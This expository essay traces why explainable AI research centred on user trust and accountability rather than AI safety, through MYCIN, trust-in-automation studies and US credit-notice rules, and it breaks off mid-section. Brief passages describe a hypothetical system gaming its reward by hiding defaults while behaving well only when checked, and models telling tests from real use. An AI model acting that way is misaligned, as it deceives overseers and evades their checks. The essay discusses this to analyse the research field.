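# Why explainable AI aimed at user trust and accountability rather than AI safety

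## Explaining a decision and inspecting a model

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research movement that builds AI systems that can give people reasons for their outputs. It takes its name from a program that DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, announced in 2016, and it had grown into a large field by about 2021. Most of its work was for people who use an AI system's advice, people it makes decisions about, and regulators.

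Researchers concerned with AI safety also wanted to see into machine-learning systems in those years, because they feared that a system could learn a goal its makers never intended without anyone noticing from the outside. Explainable AI seldom took up this worry, although much of its literature starts from the complaint that modern models are black boxes. It concentrated instead on users' trust and on who answers for a decision. This focus had to do with who paid for the research, which laws it had to satisfy, and what earlier work on human-computer interaction had taught researchers to measure.

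### Why a trained model is opaque

In ordinary software, somebody wrote each rule. If a bank's program refuses every applicant under eighteen, a programmer can find the line responsible. In machine learning, developers choose the general form of a model, collect examples with known outcomes, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody picks the individual weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant. He concedes that when Anthropic's researchers look inside a large model, they find billions of numbers that perform cognitive tasks, but it is not obvious how.

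This kind of opacity remains even when nothing is kept secret. A model's makers can print out all of its internals, which are the weights, the activations (the intermediate values that the weights produce for a given input) and the learned representations (patterns of activation that carry some piece of information). But they cannot read off what the model does with these numbers.

How hard a model is to understand depends more on its size than on its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposes a strict test called simulatability, which a model passes if a person could take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A short formula passes, but a formula with thousands of terms or a very deep decision tree fails, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network may be more transparent than either of these. Biecek and Samek (2024),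 in *Position*, hold that even ten parameters are enough to make a model hard to analyze.

### Two questions about one loan

A model small enough to work out by hand is useful for seeing what people can ask about any model. Suppose a lender scores its applicants with this formula:

score = 0.5 × income in tens of thousands − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

Suppose a lender requires a score of at least 2.0 for a loan. One applicant earns 40,000, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for three years. Her score is 2.0 − 1.6 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the lender refuses her. A training procedure found the three weights in records of old loans, so no one at the lender chose to subtract 0.8 for each missed payment. Real credit scoring is fairly similar. According to Lipton, FICO, the company behind a widely used American credit score, trains its models with logistic regression,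 which also adds up weighted inputs, and cites interpretability as a reason.

The applicant will want to know why the lender turned her down. A good answer is short: her income added 2.0 points and her years at the address 0.3, her missed payments subtracted 1.6, and her score was 1.3 points below the cutoff. She can check those figures against her own records and object if the lender has counted a payment that she made on time as missed. She does not need to know how the formula treats anyone else.

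An engineer or auditor at the lender may instead want to know what the model has learned and what it might do in other cases. The refused applicant hardly matters for this purpose. The weights imply that 16,000 of extra income cancels one missed payment at every level of income, so a person who earns 200,000, has missed ten payments and moved house last week scores exactly 2.0 and gets the loan. If the old records contained nobody like that, the lender may never have noticed, and could not learn it from even a perfectly correct explanation of the 0.7.

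Lipton describes a model, studied by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was true of the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so they survived more often. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of it. An explanation for a single patient ("your asthma lowered your predicted risk") would have described the model accurately. But people would notice the danger only if they asked what the model had learned and what would happen if it were used in a new setting.

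Biecek and Samek describe a similar division within explainable AI as two cultures, BLUE XAI and RED XAI. BLUE XAI serves customers, patients and other lay users, mostly while a system is in use. Their example is a bank customer with a credit score. Explanations for these users should be simple and easy to understand. RED XAI serves developers and researchers, mostly during training, and its explanations should be faithful to the model and useful for fixing it. The colors come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it.

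Explaining a decision and inspecting a model also require different evidence. A lender can often answer the applicant using the inputs and output of her own case, perhaps with a few variations. An inspector needs to know about cases that have not come up. That knowledge can come from what *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) calls global methods, which aim to explain a model's overall behavior across many inputs, or from the model's internals. Barez and colleagues explain that internals matter because two models with identical inputs and outputs can carry out radically different computations, one relying on a sound regularity and the other on a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

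Explaining a decision and inspecting a model have different standards of success, and this is perhaps the hardest difference to keep straight. An explanation for the applicant has to make sense to her and give her something to dispute. Lipton argues that where decisions must be contestable, an explanation should rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and should come with a way to change the decision if they are. An account for the inspector has to match the model and hold up on new cases, and it can be highly technical. Confusing these standards causes practical problems. Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers often demand studies with ordinary users even for debugging tools those users will never see, which makes advanced methods for developers harder to publish.

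### The basic terms

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a neural network that has millions of weights. It can no longer read the reasons for a refusal off the model, so it uses a second program that changes the applicant's inputs slightly, measures how the score changes, and reports that her missed payments counted most. This report is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, often without looking inside the model. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) notes that the approach became popular because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It also lets the lender keep its most accurate model. Lipton grants that such explanations can be informative, but warns that a method tuned to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading explanations.

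Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes, as opposed to what a person finds plausible. If the lender tells our applicant that she hasn't been in her current job long enough, she may well believe it, since lenders do care about that. The explanation is plausible but entirely unfaithful, because the formula has no input for employment.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show how easily an explanation can help users without being faithful to the system's reasoning. They imagine a language system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for its answer, but actually picks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to accept answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do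 with how the system reached its answers. An experiment that measured only user performance would rate these explanations a success. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment of an explanation's quality. This matters a good deal for the explainable AI movement, which often measured its results on users.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes another simple check from earlier research, which is to randomize the model's weights and run the explanation method again. If the lender's second program still puts missed payments first whatever numbers replace 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, it was never describing the model. Passing the check proves much less than failing it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. *Enhancing Understanding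 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models.

Appropriate trust, also called calibrated trust, is reliance that matches how reliable a system is, so more trust is not always better. A loan officer with appropriate trust in the formula follows it on ordinary files and overrules it on the applicant with ten missed payments. *Trust in AI* (2022) cites experiments in which people gave more autonomy to transparent models than to black boxes even when the transparent models performed worse. Expertise offers limited protection against misplaced trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han and Ektefaie (2023) found that laypeople's trust in post-hoc explanations depended on how faithful the explanations were, while domain experts' trust depended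 on whether the explanations agreed with what they already believed.

Algorithmic accountability is the demand that those who use automated decisions answer for them to the people affected, to courts or to regulators, so it concerns the lender more than the model. The lender owes the applicant a reason for the refusal and may have to defend the weight of 0.8 to an authority that suspects discrimination. An explanation helps here if it lets someone outside the lender challenge what the lender did.

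The remaining terms come from research on AI safety. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the objectives its designers intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes it as creating systems "aligned with our goals". A misaligned objective is a learned goal that differs from the intended one. A formula with three weights is too simple to have goals in any interesting sense, so suppose the lender hands its whole loan business to a learning system and rewards it for a low rate of recorded defaults. The lender wants borrowers to repay, but the system might learn to prevent defaults from being recorded, for instance by offering a new loan to every borrower who is about to miss a payment. It could still refuse our applicant with a score of 0.7 and give her a true reason.

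A threat model specifies who or what might cause harm, and with what abilities and aims, so that a method can be tested against that threat. In the loan case, the threat could be a lender that hides a discriminatory reason behind an acceptable one. It could also be applicants who game the score. Lipton notes that people can raise their credit ratings by requesting higher credit limits, which doesn't improve their ability to repay. Or the threat could be the learning system itself, if it behaves well only when the lender checks. An explanation method that works against a dishonest lender may be useless against such a system.

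### Two senses of safety

Both research communities use the word "safety", but often mean different things by it. In the engineering sense, a safe system makes few harmful errors. To make its formula safe in this sense, the lender counts wrongful refusals and bad loans, tests the formula on files not used in training, and corrects the errors it finds. In the other sense, safety means protection against a system that pursues the wrong goal, perhaps very competently and with almost no errors.

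Recent safety documents treat these separately. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the risks from malfunctions into "reliability challenges" and "loss of control". Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists fabricated information, flawed code and misleading medical advice under reliability. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which deals with AI of broadly human-level ability, the distinction matters in practice because standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk where there is no adversary, as with plain mistakes. The document treats misalignment as a separate problem with its own strategy.

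Tests are weaker evidence in that second case because passing them may serve the system's wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This is the main argument for examining a model's internals when the concern is a misaligned objective. It does not prove that doing so works, and Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the argument, say the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested.

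### A contrast of emphasis

Research on explaining decisions to people overlaps with research on inspecting models. Biecek and Samek count the search for bugs in faulty models as part of explainable AI, and they place in that tradition one of the field's best-known papers, whose title begins "Why should I trust you?" and which includes a picture of a misclassified husky. In language research, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace analyses of what neural networks represent internally back to 2016, among scholars with no particular stake in AI safety. Safety researchers took up language models several years later under the name of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.

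The imbalance was still real. Biecek and Samek found that most of the highly cited 2023 reviews of explainable AI they examined focused on trust, fairness and the needs of lay users, and only a few on finding faults in models. Their sample was small, and they were arguing for more work on finding faults. Safety researchers have also borrowed the other side's reasons when it suited them. Amodei argues for interpretability mainly because of the danger of deceptive or power-seeking AI, but he also mentions that lenders cannot use opaque models to assess mortgages where the law requires them to explain their decisions.

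## Expert systems and the first explanations for users, 1975 to 2005

Researchers began building explanations for users in the 1970s, for expert systems, which were not opaque in the way a trained model is. An expert system stored its knowledge as if-then rules, which people wrote after questioning specialists, and a separate program called the rule interpreter applied them to a case. The best-known example was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University developed to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. The group could read every rule, but doubted that doctors would take a computer's advice without hearing the reasons.

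Explanation had begun as a programmer's tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by MYCIN's developers, Edward Shortliffe first added a command called RULE to help with debugging. It displayed the rule the program was trying to apply, written in the programming language Lisp. At its weekly meetings, the group noticed that showing the same rule in English would help justify the program's questions to a physician. Over the next two years Randall Davis turned RULE into a command called WHY and added another called HOW.

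### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backward from its goal. To identify an organism, it gathered the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity and checked their conditions. If a condition depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and MYCIN looked for rules that could establish it. The physician had to supply facts that no rule could, such as laboratory results. MYCIN recorded the search in a history tree, which placed each goal below the rule that had made it necessary.

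Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation about a blood culture. It uses three rules, slightly simplified here:

- Rule 027 gives evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism is facultative (able to live with or without oxygen) and 0.2 that it is anaerobic.
- Rule 037: if the organism is a gram-negative, facultative rod and the patient did not catch the infection in a hospital, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it belongs to the category Enterobacteriaceae.
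- Rule 003: if the culture came from a sterile source and the organism resembles a member of its category in certain properties, there is evidence of strength 0.9 that it is that member.

To identify the organism, MYCIN's interpreter tries Rule 003. This rule requires the organism's category, so the interpreter then tries Rule 037. MYCIN already has the stain, the shape and the oxygen requirement, but not where the patient caught the infection, so it prompts the physician for that information.

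If the physician types WHY, MYCIN displays Rule 037 and separates the conditions it has established from the one it has not yet established. A second WHY moves one step up the history tree, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism. HOW moves down the tree, so if the physician types HOW with the number of the condition about oxygen, MYCIN displays the conclusions of Rule 027. If the physician types HOW for the gram stain condition, MYCIN refers to the physician's answer to question 11.

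The strengths are certainty factors, which measure how strongly one should believe a rule's conclusion if its conditions definitely hold. Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan had published the method for combining them in 1975, in *A Model of Inexact Reasoning in Medicine*. If the certainty so far is x and a new rule contributes y in the same direction, the result is x + y(1 − x). In another of Scott and colleagues' examples, the physician estimated the certainty that the organism was E. coli at 0.3, and three rules then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. The last rule must have contributed about 0.42, because 0.55 + 0.42 × 0.45 is roughly 0.74. MYCIN listed these steps on request, so a physician who doubted the result could see which rule had changed it most.

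### Why faithfulness came almost free

These explanations were faithful because MYCIN generated them from the same code that its interpreter executed. Every rule was built from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had an English template with blanks. To explain a rule, MYCIN filled in the templates from the rule's code, so changing a rule also changed its explanation.

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares this method with "canned text", Swartout's term for messages that a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of a program. If a programmer revises the code but forgets to update the message, the user reads an explanation that no longer matches what the program does. Explanations generated directly from the code avoid this problem.

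MYCIN could read its rules but not its interpreter, so programmers built the interpreter's workings into separate routines, which they called specialists. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the specialists, some explanations would have become false. The explanations were also faithful only to the program, not to a doctor's thinking. Scott and colleagues were content for MYCIN to use knowledge similar to an expert's and reach similar answers, without imitating how the expert reasons.

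So researchers on MYCIN seldom had to ask whether an explanation described the computation, and could concentrate on whether it satisfied the reader. The first question became a central problem once post-hoc methods arrived.

### What physicians asked for in 1981

In 1973 Anthony Gorry of MIT wrote that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it had to give its reasons in terms they could understand and correct. The Stanford group extended this argument to physicians who would use the program but not improve it. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, published by Scott, Clancey and colleagues in 1977, opens with the claim that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Sponsors of the work included the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA.

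Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, a study first published in 1981, put figures on the idea. They surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not. Nearly half of the whole sample had no experience with computers. The physicians rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the average ratings:

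| A consultation system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
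| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Physicians surveyed by Teach and Shortliffe ranked explanation first among 15 requirements for a computer consultation system. The two researchers concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were highly accurate.

The table does not show whether physicians cared more about explanations than about correct diagnoses, because the survey never asked them to choose between a system that explains its advice and one that is right more often. The items on accuracy asked whether a system should *never* be wrong, and a doctor who knows that human consultants make mistakes can sensibly say no. The physicians also reported only what they expected to want, which does not show whether explanations would improve their decisions. Over half of the sample had signed up for a course on the subject,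 and Teach and Shortliffe admit that they cannot generalize with certainty to the whole profession.

The survey still gave the field a clear target. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". In the same year, Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) wrote that a program's reasoning steps must "seem logical" whatever the user's level of expertise. Both standards refer to the user's reaction. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* openly lists persuasion among five reasons for explaining, along with understanding, debugging, education and acceptance. It argues that physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do with a program's advice, so they need to know why the advice is right. This is a respectable argument for persuasion, and it is already close to an argument from accountability.

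### Why a trace does not justify a rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and soon came across a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. MYCIN could only show him the rule again. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, also by Clancey, explains that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could prescribe correctly without this fact, so nobody had put it in.

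The gap became a practical problem when Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a program called GUIDON. Much of what the students needed was implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. For example, a rule could list the patient's age before alcoholism so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. The printed rule contained both conditions but no reason for their order. The order of the rules themselves was often arbitrary, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which depended on when people had entered them. A student who wondered why MYCIN had asked one question before another might therefore be looking for a medical reason that did not exist.

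Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. One of MYCIN's rules links steroid treatment to certain bacteria as possible causes of meningitis. Its support is the causal explanation that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structure is the medical classification of the possibilities, for instance into common and unusual causes of meningitis. Strategy is the plan behind asking about steroids at this point, which is to look for anything that widens the range of possible causes.

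NEOMYCIN, which Clancey and his colleagues were developing by late 1979, put the diagnostic strategy into separate rules called metarules. A metarule described how to conduct a diagnosis in general, without mentioning any particular disease. Diane Warner Hasling and Clancey then built an explanation feature for NEOMYCIN, similar to WHY and HOW. Its explanations could draw on the strategy because the strategy was now in the program, but translating a metarule into English was no longer enough to produce a useful explanation. The explanation also had to relate the general strategy to the patient at hand.

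Swartout found the same gap in a program at MIT that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is even slightly too high. In 1979 he let medical students and fellows use the program and recorded the questions they asked aloud. A trace could answer questions about the program's methods, but not about why a step was medically reasonable. The program could report that it cut the dose to 0.75 of normal when blood calcium was high, and that it added calcium to a list of reasons, which was a bookkeeping step, but it could not explain why calcium mattered. Swartout compares such a program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

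His solution, XPLAIN, wrote the advice program automatically and recorded why it wrote each part. People first gave it two kinds of knowledge. The first was a model of causes. In the digitalis case, high calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The second was a set of general principles. For example, if a condition makes a drug's dangerous effect worse, the program should check for the condition and reduce the dose if it is present.

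XPLAIN searched the causal model for conditions that fit the principle, found calcium and potassium, and wrote a separate check for each. When a physician asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN went back through the record and showed the chain of causes that had led it to write the check. If the physician asked about calcium next, it gave a shorter explanation and pointed out the analogy with potassium.

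XPLAIN's justifications were also faithful, because they came from a record of how the program was written. However, they were only as good as the causal model, and a developer still had to supply some of the numbers by hand. XPLAIN's method also has no obvious counterpart in machine learning, because training produces weights without deriving them from medical principles.

Clancey himself became less confident about justifications. He had noticed that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, and that when they tried, they gave their reasons slowly and tentatively. By 1993 he regarded a justification as a record of why someone had designed a rule as they did, useful for improving the rule later, and no longer as proof that it was true. He wrote that people could give any number of rationalizations for the same rule, depending on the circumstances. A convincing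 justification may therefore have little to do with the reasoning that produced the decision.

### Measuring explanations by their effect on people

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested whether explanations made professionals more willing to accept advice. Twenty practicing auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system could provide a trace of its inferences, a justification of them, or an account of its overall strategy. Clancey had drawn much the same distinctions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most.

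This supported Clancey and Swartout, who had said that users want more than a trace. But Ye and Johnson measured acceptance, so a justification that made the auditors more confident in a wrong conclusion would also have counted as a success.

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, studied MovieLens, a website that recommends films by finding people with similar tastes and averaging their ratings. They showed 78 users 21 different explanations of a film recommendation and asked, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to see the film. The most effective explanation was a simple bar chart that grouped similar users' ratings into good, neutral and bad. A statement of how often MovieLens had been right for the user came a close second, although it did not explain why the system chose this film. Some explanations scored lower than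 no explanation. A further study could not establish whether explanations helped people choose films they would enjoy.

An explanation that only persuades can look good even in a test of users' decisions. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice in 100 cases and is right in 80, and a user who rejects its advice takes the opposite answer. Without explanations, the user accepts 60% of both the right and the wrong advice. Purely persuasive explanations raise both rates to 90%. With informative explanations, the user accepts 90% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice.

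| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 12 | 60 | 56 |
| Persuasive only | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Informative | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation scores highest when researchers measure acceptance. It also looks like a clear improvement when they measure correct decisions and compare it only with no explanation, because the system is usually right and users who agree with it more often make more correct decisions. The harm appears only in the third column, where the user accepts 18 pieces of wrong advice instead of 12. To distinguish persuasion from understanding, researchers have to include cases in which the system is wrong and count them separately.

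### Misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance

Researchers who studied pilots, ships' crews and plant operators had terms for this problem. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as relying on automation too much, for example by failing to monitor it, and disuse as neglecting automation that would help. They define abuse as designers and managers automating a task without due regard for the people who have to work with the result.

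Disuse often begins with false alarms, and it is hard to avoid when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of flights without one. Over 1,000 flights, the crew can expect about ten false alarms and one real one. Ignoring an alarm will usually be the right decision, but ignoring the real one could be fatal.

The phrase "appropriate reliance" comes from the subtitle of Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, roughly the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that trust guides but does not fully determine. Their example of misplaced trust is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who kept following an automated navigation system after it malfunctioned, until the ship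 ran aground.

Lee and See took the idea of calibrated trust from earlier work by Bonnie Muir and others. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. They added the concept of resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an operator trusts a system that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time, that trust has poor resolution. They advised designers to aim for appropriate trust, which favors the informative explanation in the table above over the persuasive one.

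Lee and See also argued that operators' trust should rest on knowing the automation's performance, the process by which it works, and its purpose, meaning what its designers built it to do. MYCIN's explanations fall under process. The framework differs most from the later concerns of AI safety in its treatment of purpose. An autopilot or a ship's navigation system does not learn its own objectives, so Lee and See could treat purpose as something for designers to communicate. They had no reason to ask how an operator might discover that a machine's purpose differed from the one its designers intended.

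### What later documents cite

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the announcement inviting researchers to join its program, describes early AI systems as producing traces of their inferences that could serve as explanations. For MYCIN, it cites Shortliffe and Buchanan's 1975 paper, which is mainly about certainty factors. For Swartout's work, it cites a 1991 article he wrote with Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore. It does not cite Clancey or the survey of physicians.

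The announcement's main goal is for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The wording is very close to Lee and See's and probably draws on their work, but the announcement cites neither them nor Parasuraman and Riley. It doesn't cite Herlocker and his colleagues either, but it is indirectly connected to their work through Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), whose method it presents as a promising direction. That paper, "Why should I trust you?", cites Herlocker's MovieLens experiment as evidence that explanations can increase people's acceptance of recommendations.

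DARPA also cites a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso on a military training game in which trainees could, after a mission, question computer-controlled soldiers about their behavior. The paper's title already contained the words "explainable artificial intelligence".

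## Credit refusals and bank model rules, 1970 to 2026

Two federal laws required lenders in the United States to give people reasons for their decisions long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers decisions that rely on reports from credit bureaus, the companies that collect people's borrowing records. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Congress added a right to reasons in 1976, around the time the Stanford group was programming MYCIN to respond to WHY. Lenders call the resulting statement an adverse action notice.

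A lender must give a rejected applicant accurate reasons whether or not she finds them convincing, whereas MYCIN's explanations had to persuade physicians who were free to ignore the program. In 2011 bank supervisors also published guidance on how banks should check their own models. By the time DARPA announced its program, American finance had one set of rules for explaining refusals to applicants and another for evaluating models.

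### What the notice must contain

A refusal is the most familiar adverse action, but closing an account or declining to raise a credit limit can also count. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The lender must give its specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, restated the rule in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A lender cannot just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. If our applicant's lender truthfully told her only that she scored 0.7 and needed 2.0, it would still break the rule.

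The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on the regulation, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". However, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. If an application passes a lender's scoring system but an employee then rejects it, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

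This is a weak requirement of faithfulness. It rules out the invented reason about our applicant's current job, but the lender could comply by writing "missed payments" and "income" without giving her the weights or the cutoff.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies more widely, to anyone who turns a person down because of a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers. Since July 21, 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, has required creditors to disclose any credit score they used in the decision (Federal Reserve, 2011). They must also disclose the "key factors" that lowered it. According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), the statute defines these as the relevant reasons for the individual's score, in order of importance and generally no more than four.

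The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the reasons for a decision, which can differ from the key factors behind a credit score. Suppose a car lender buys a credit score from a bureau, finds it acceptable, and refuses the loan because the car is too old. The key factors might be high card balances and a short credit history, neither of which was the reason for the refusal. The official comments therefore state that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the Act.

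### Why Congress wanted lenders to give reasons

A federal appeals court wrote in 1983 that the notice had the "twin goals of consumer protection and education". Protection here mainly means deterrence, because a lender that knows it must explain a refusal has less room to discriminate. Education means applicants learn what to improve and can correct mistakes. The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 amendments also expected the notices to help competition among lenders. The CFPB cited all these purposes in 2022.

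The notice works well for correcting mistakes. If our applicant's two missed payments belong to someone with a similar name, she can see from the words "missed payments" where to look, and correcting the record would raise her score from 0.7 to 2.3 and get her the loan. The notice is much weaker as evidence of discrimination, because discrimination often becomes visible only when somebody compares many applicants, and each applicant sees only her own notice. The deterrence argument avoids this problem because it concerns what a lender does before it decides.

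Neither goal requires the applicant to learn whether the scoring system works. Lenders also had trouble meeting the narrower duty in the notice rules. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022* lists failures to follow these rules among the most common violations that Federal Reserve examiners found at the banks they supervised.

### Working out the reasons for one refusal

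Lenders that use scoring systems usually choose their reasons for refusing credit from a list of standard phrases, known as reason codes. To choose them, a lender needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. For example, her income adds points to her score, but it may still have hurt her chances if other applicants earn more.

Take a reference applicant who earns 60,000, has missed no payments and has lived at one address for five years. The reference score is 3.0 − 0 + 0.5 = 3.5. For each input, the shortfall is

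shortfall = weight × (reference value − applicant's value)

For missed payments, this gives −0.8 × (0 − 2) = 1.6. For income it gives 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1.0, and for years at the address 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2. The shortfalls add up to 2.8, the gap between 3.5 and 0.7. The lender would list missed payments first, then income, then length of residence.

The official comments accept a comparison with either the average of all applicants or the average of those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing score. They also accept other methods that produce substantially similar results. Suppose that applicants on average earn 60,000, have missed 0.5 payments and have lived at one address for five years, while those who barely passed earn 56,000 on average, have missed 1.5 payments and have the same five years at one address.

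| Reference | Reference score | Missed payments | Income | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference applicant above | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average of all applicants | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Missed payments rank first in the top two rows, but income ranks first in the bottom row. People who barely passed had often missed payments too, but made up for it with higher incomes. The formula and the applicant are the same in every row, and the lender could defend either ranking as accurate.

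With only three inputs, the lender could list them all. A lender whose system uses thirty inputs has to leave most out, so the choice of reference can determine which four reasons the applicant sees.

The ranking can also mislead her about what to do next. If she reads that income was the main reason and raises hers to 56,000, she will score 1.5 and the lender will refuse her again. Without the two missed payments she would score 2.3. The notice does not have to tell her what changes would be enough for approval, which researchers later studied as "recourse".

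The notice also doesn't show how the formula treats other people. If the lender changed the formula to ignore missed payments for everyone who earns more than 150,000, our applicant's shortfalls against the reference applicant would stay at 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2, and her notice would be identical. A regulator who collected thousands of notices might see a pattern among the refusals, but lenders send no statement of reasons to people whose loans they should have refused.

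### How the rules reached explanation research

The calculation works because the formula only adds. Suppose a more complex model also subtracts 0.5 from anyone who has missed a payment and earns less than 50,000. Our applicant now scores 0.2, which is 3.3 points below the reference applicant. Removing her missed payments would gain her 2.1 points, because this would also remove the extra penalty. Raising her income to 60,000 would gain her 1.5 for the same reason, and two more years at her address would gain her 0.2. These gains add up to 3.8, which is 0.5 more than the gap, because the calculation counts the penalty twice.

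Nothing in the model determines the correct way to divide the 0.5, so somebody has to choose. SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides it equally when the comparison is with a single reference. This is a sensible convention, and it gives 1.85 for missed payments, 1.25 for income and 0.2 for the address, which add up to 3.3. For the original formula, SHAP gives the same shortfalls as the hand calculation. So a lender that wanted to replace its formula with a neural network could find much of what it needed for reason codes in explainable AI research.

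In 2018, FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge for researchers with Google and several universities. Teams received about 10,000 anonymized records of homeowners who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. They had to predict which borrowers would fall seriously behind on their payments and explain the predictions.

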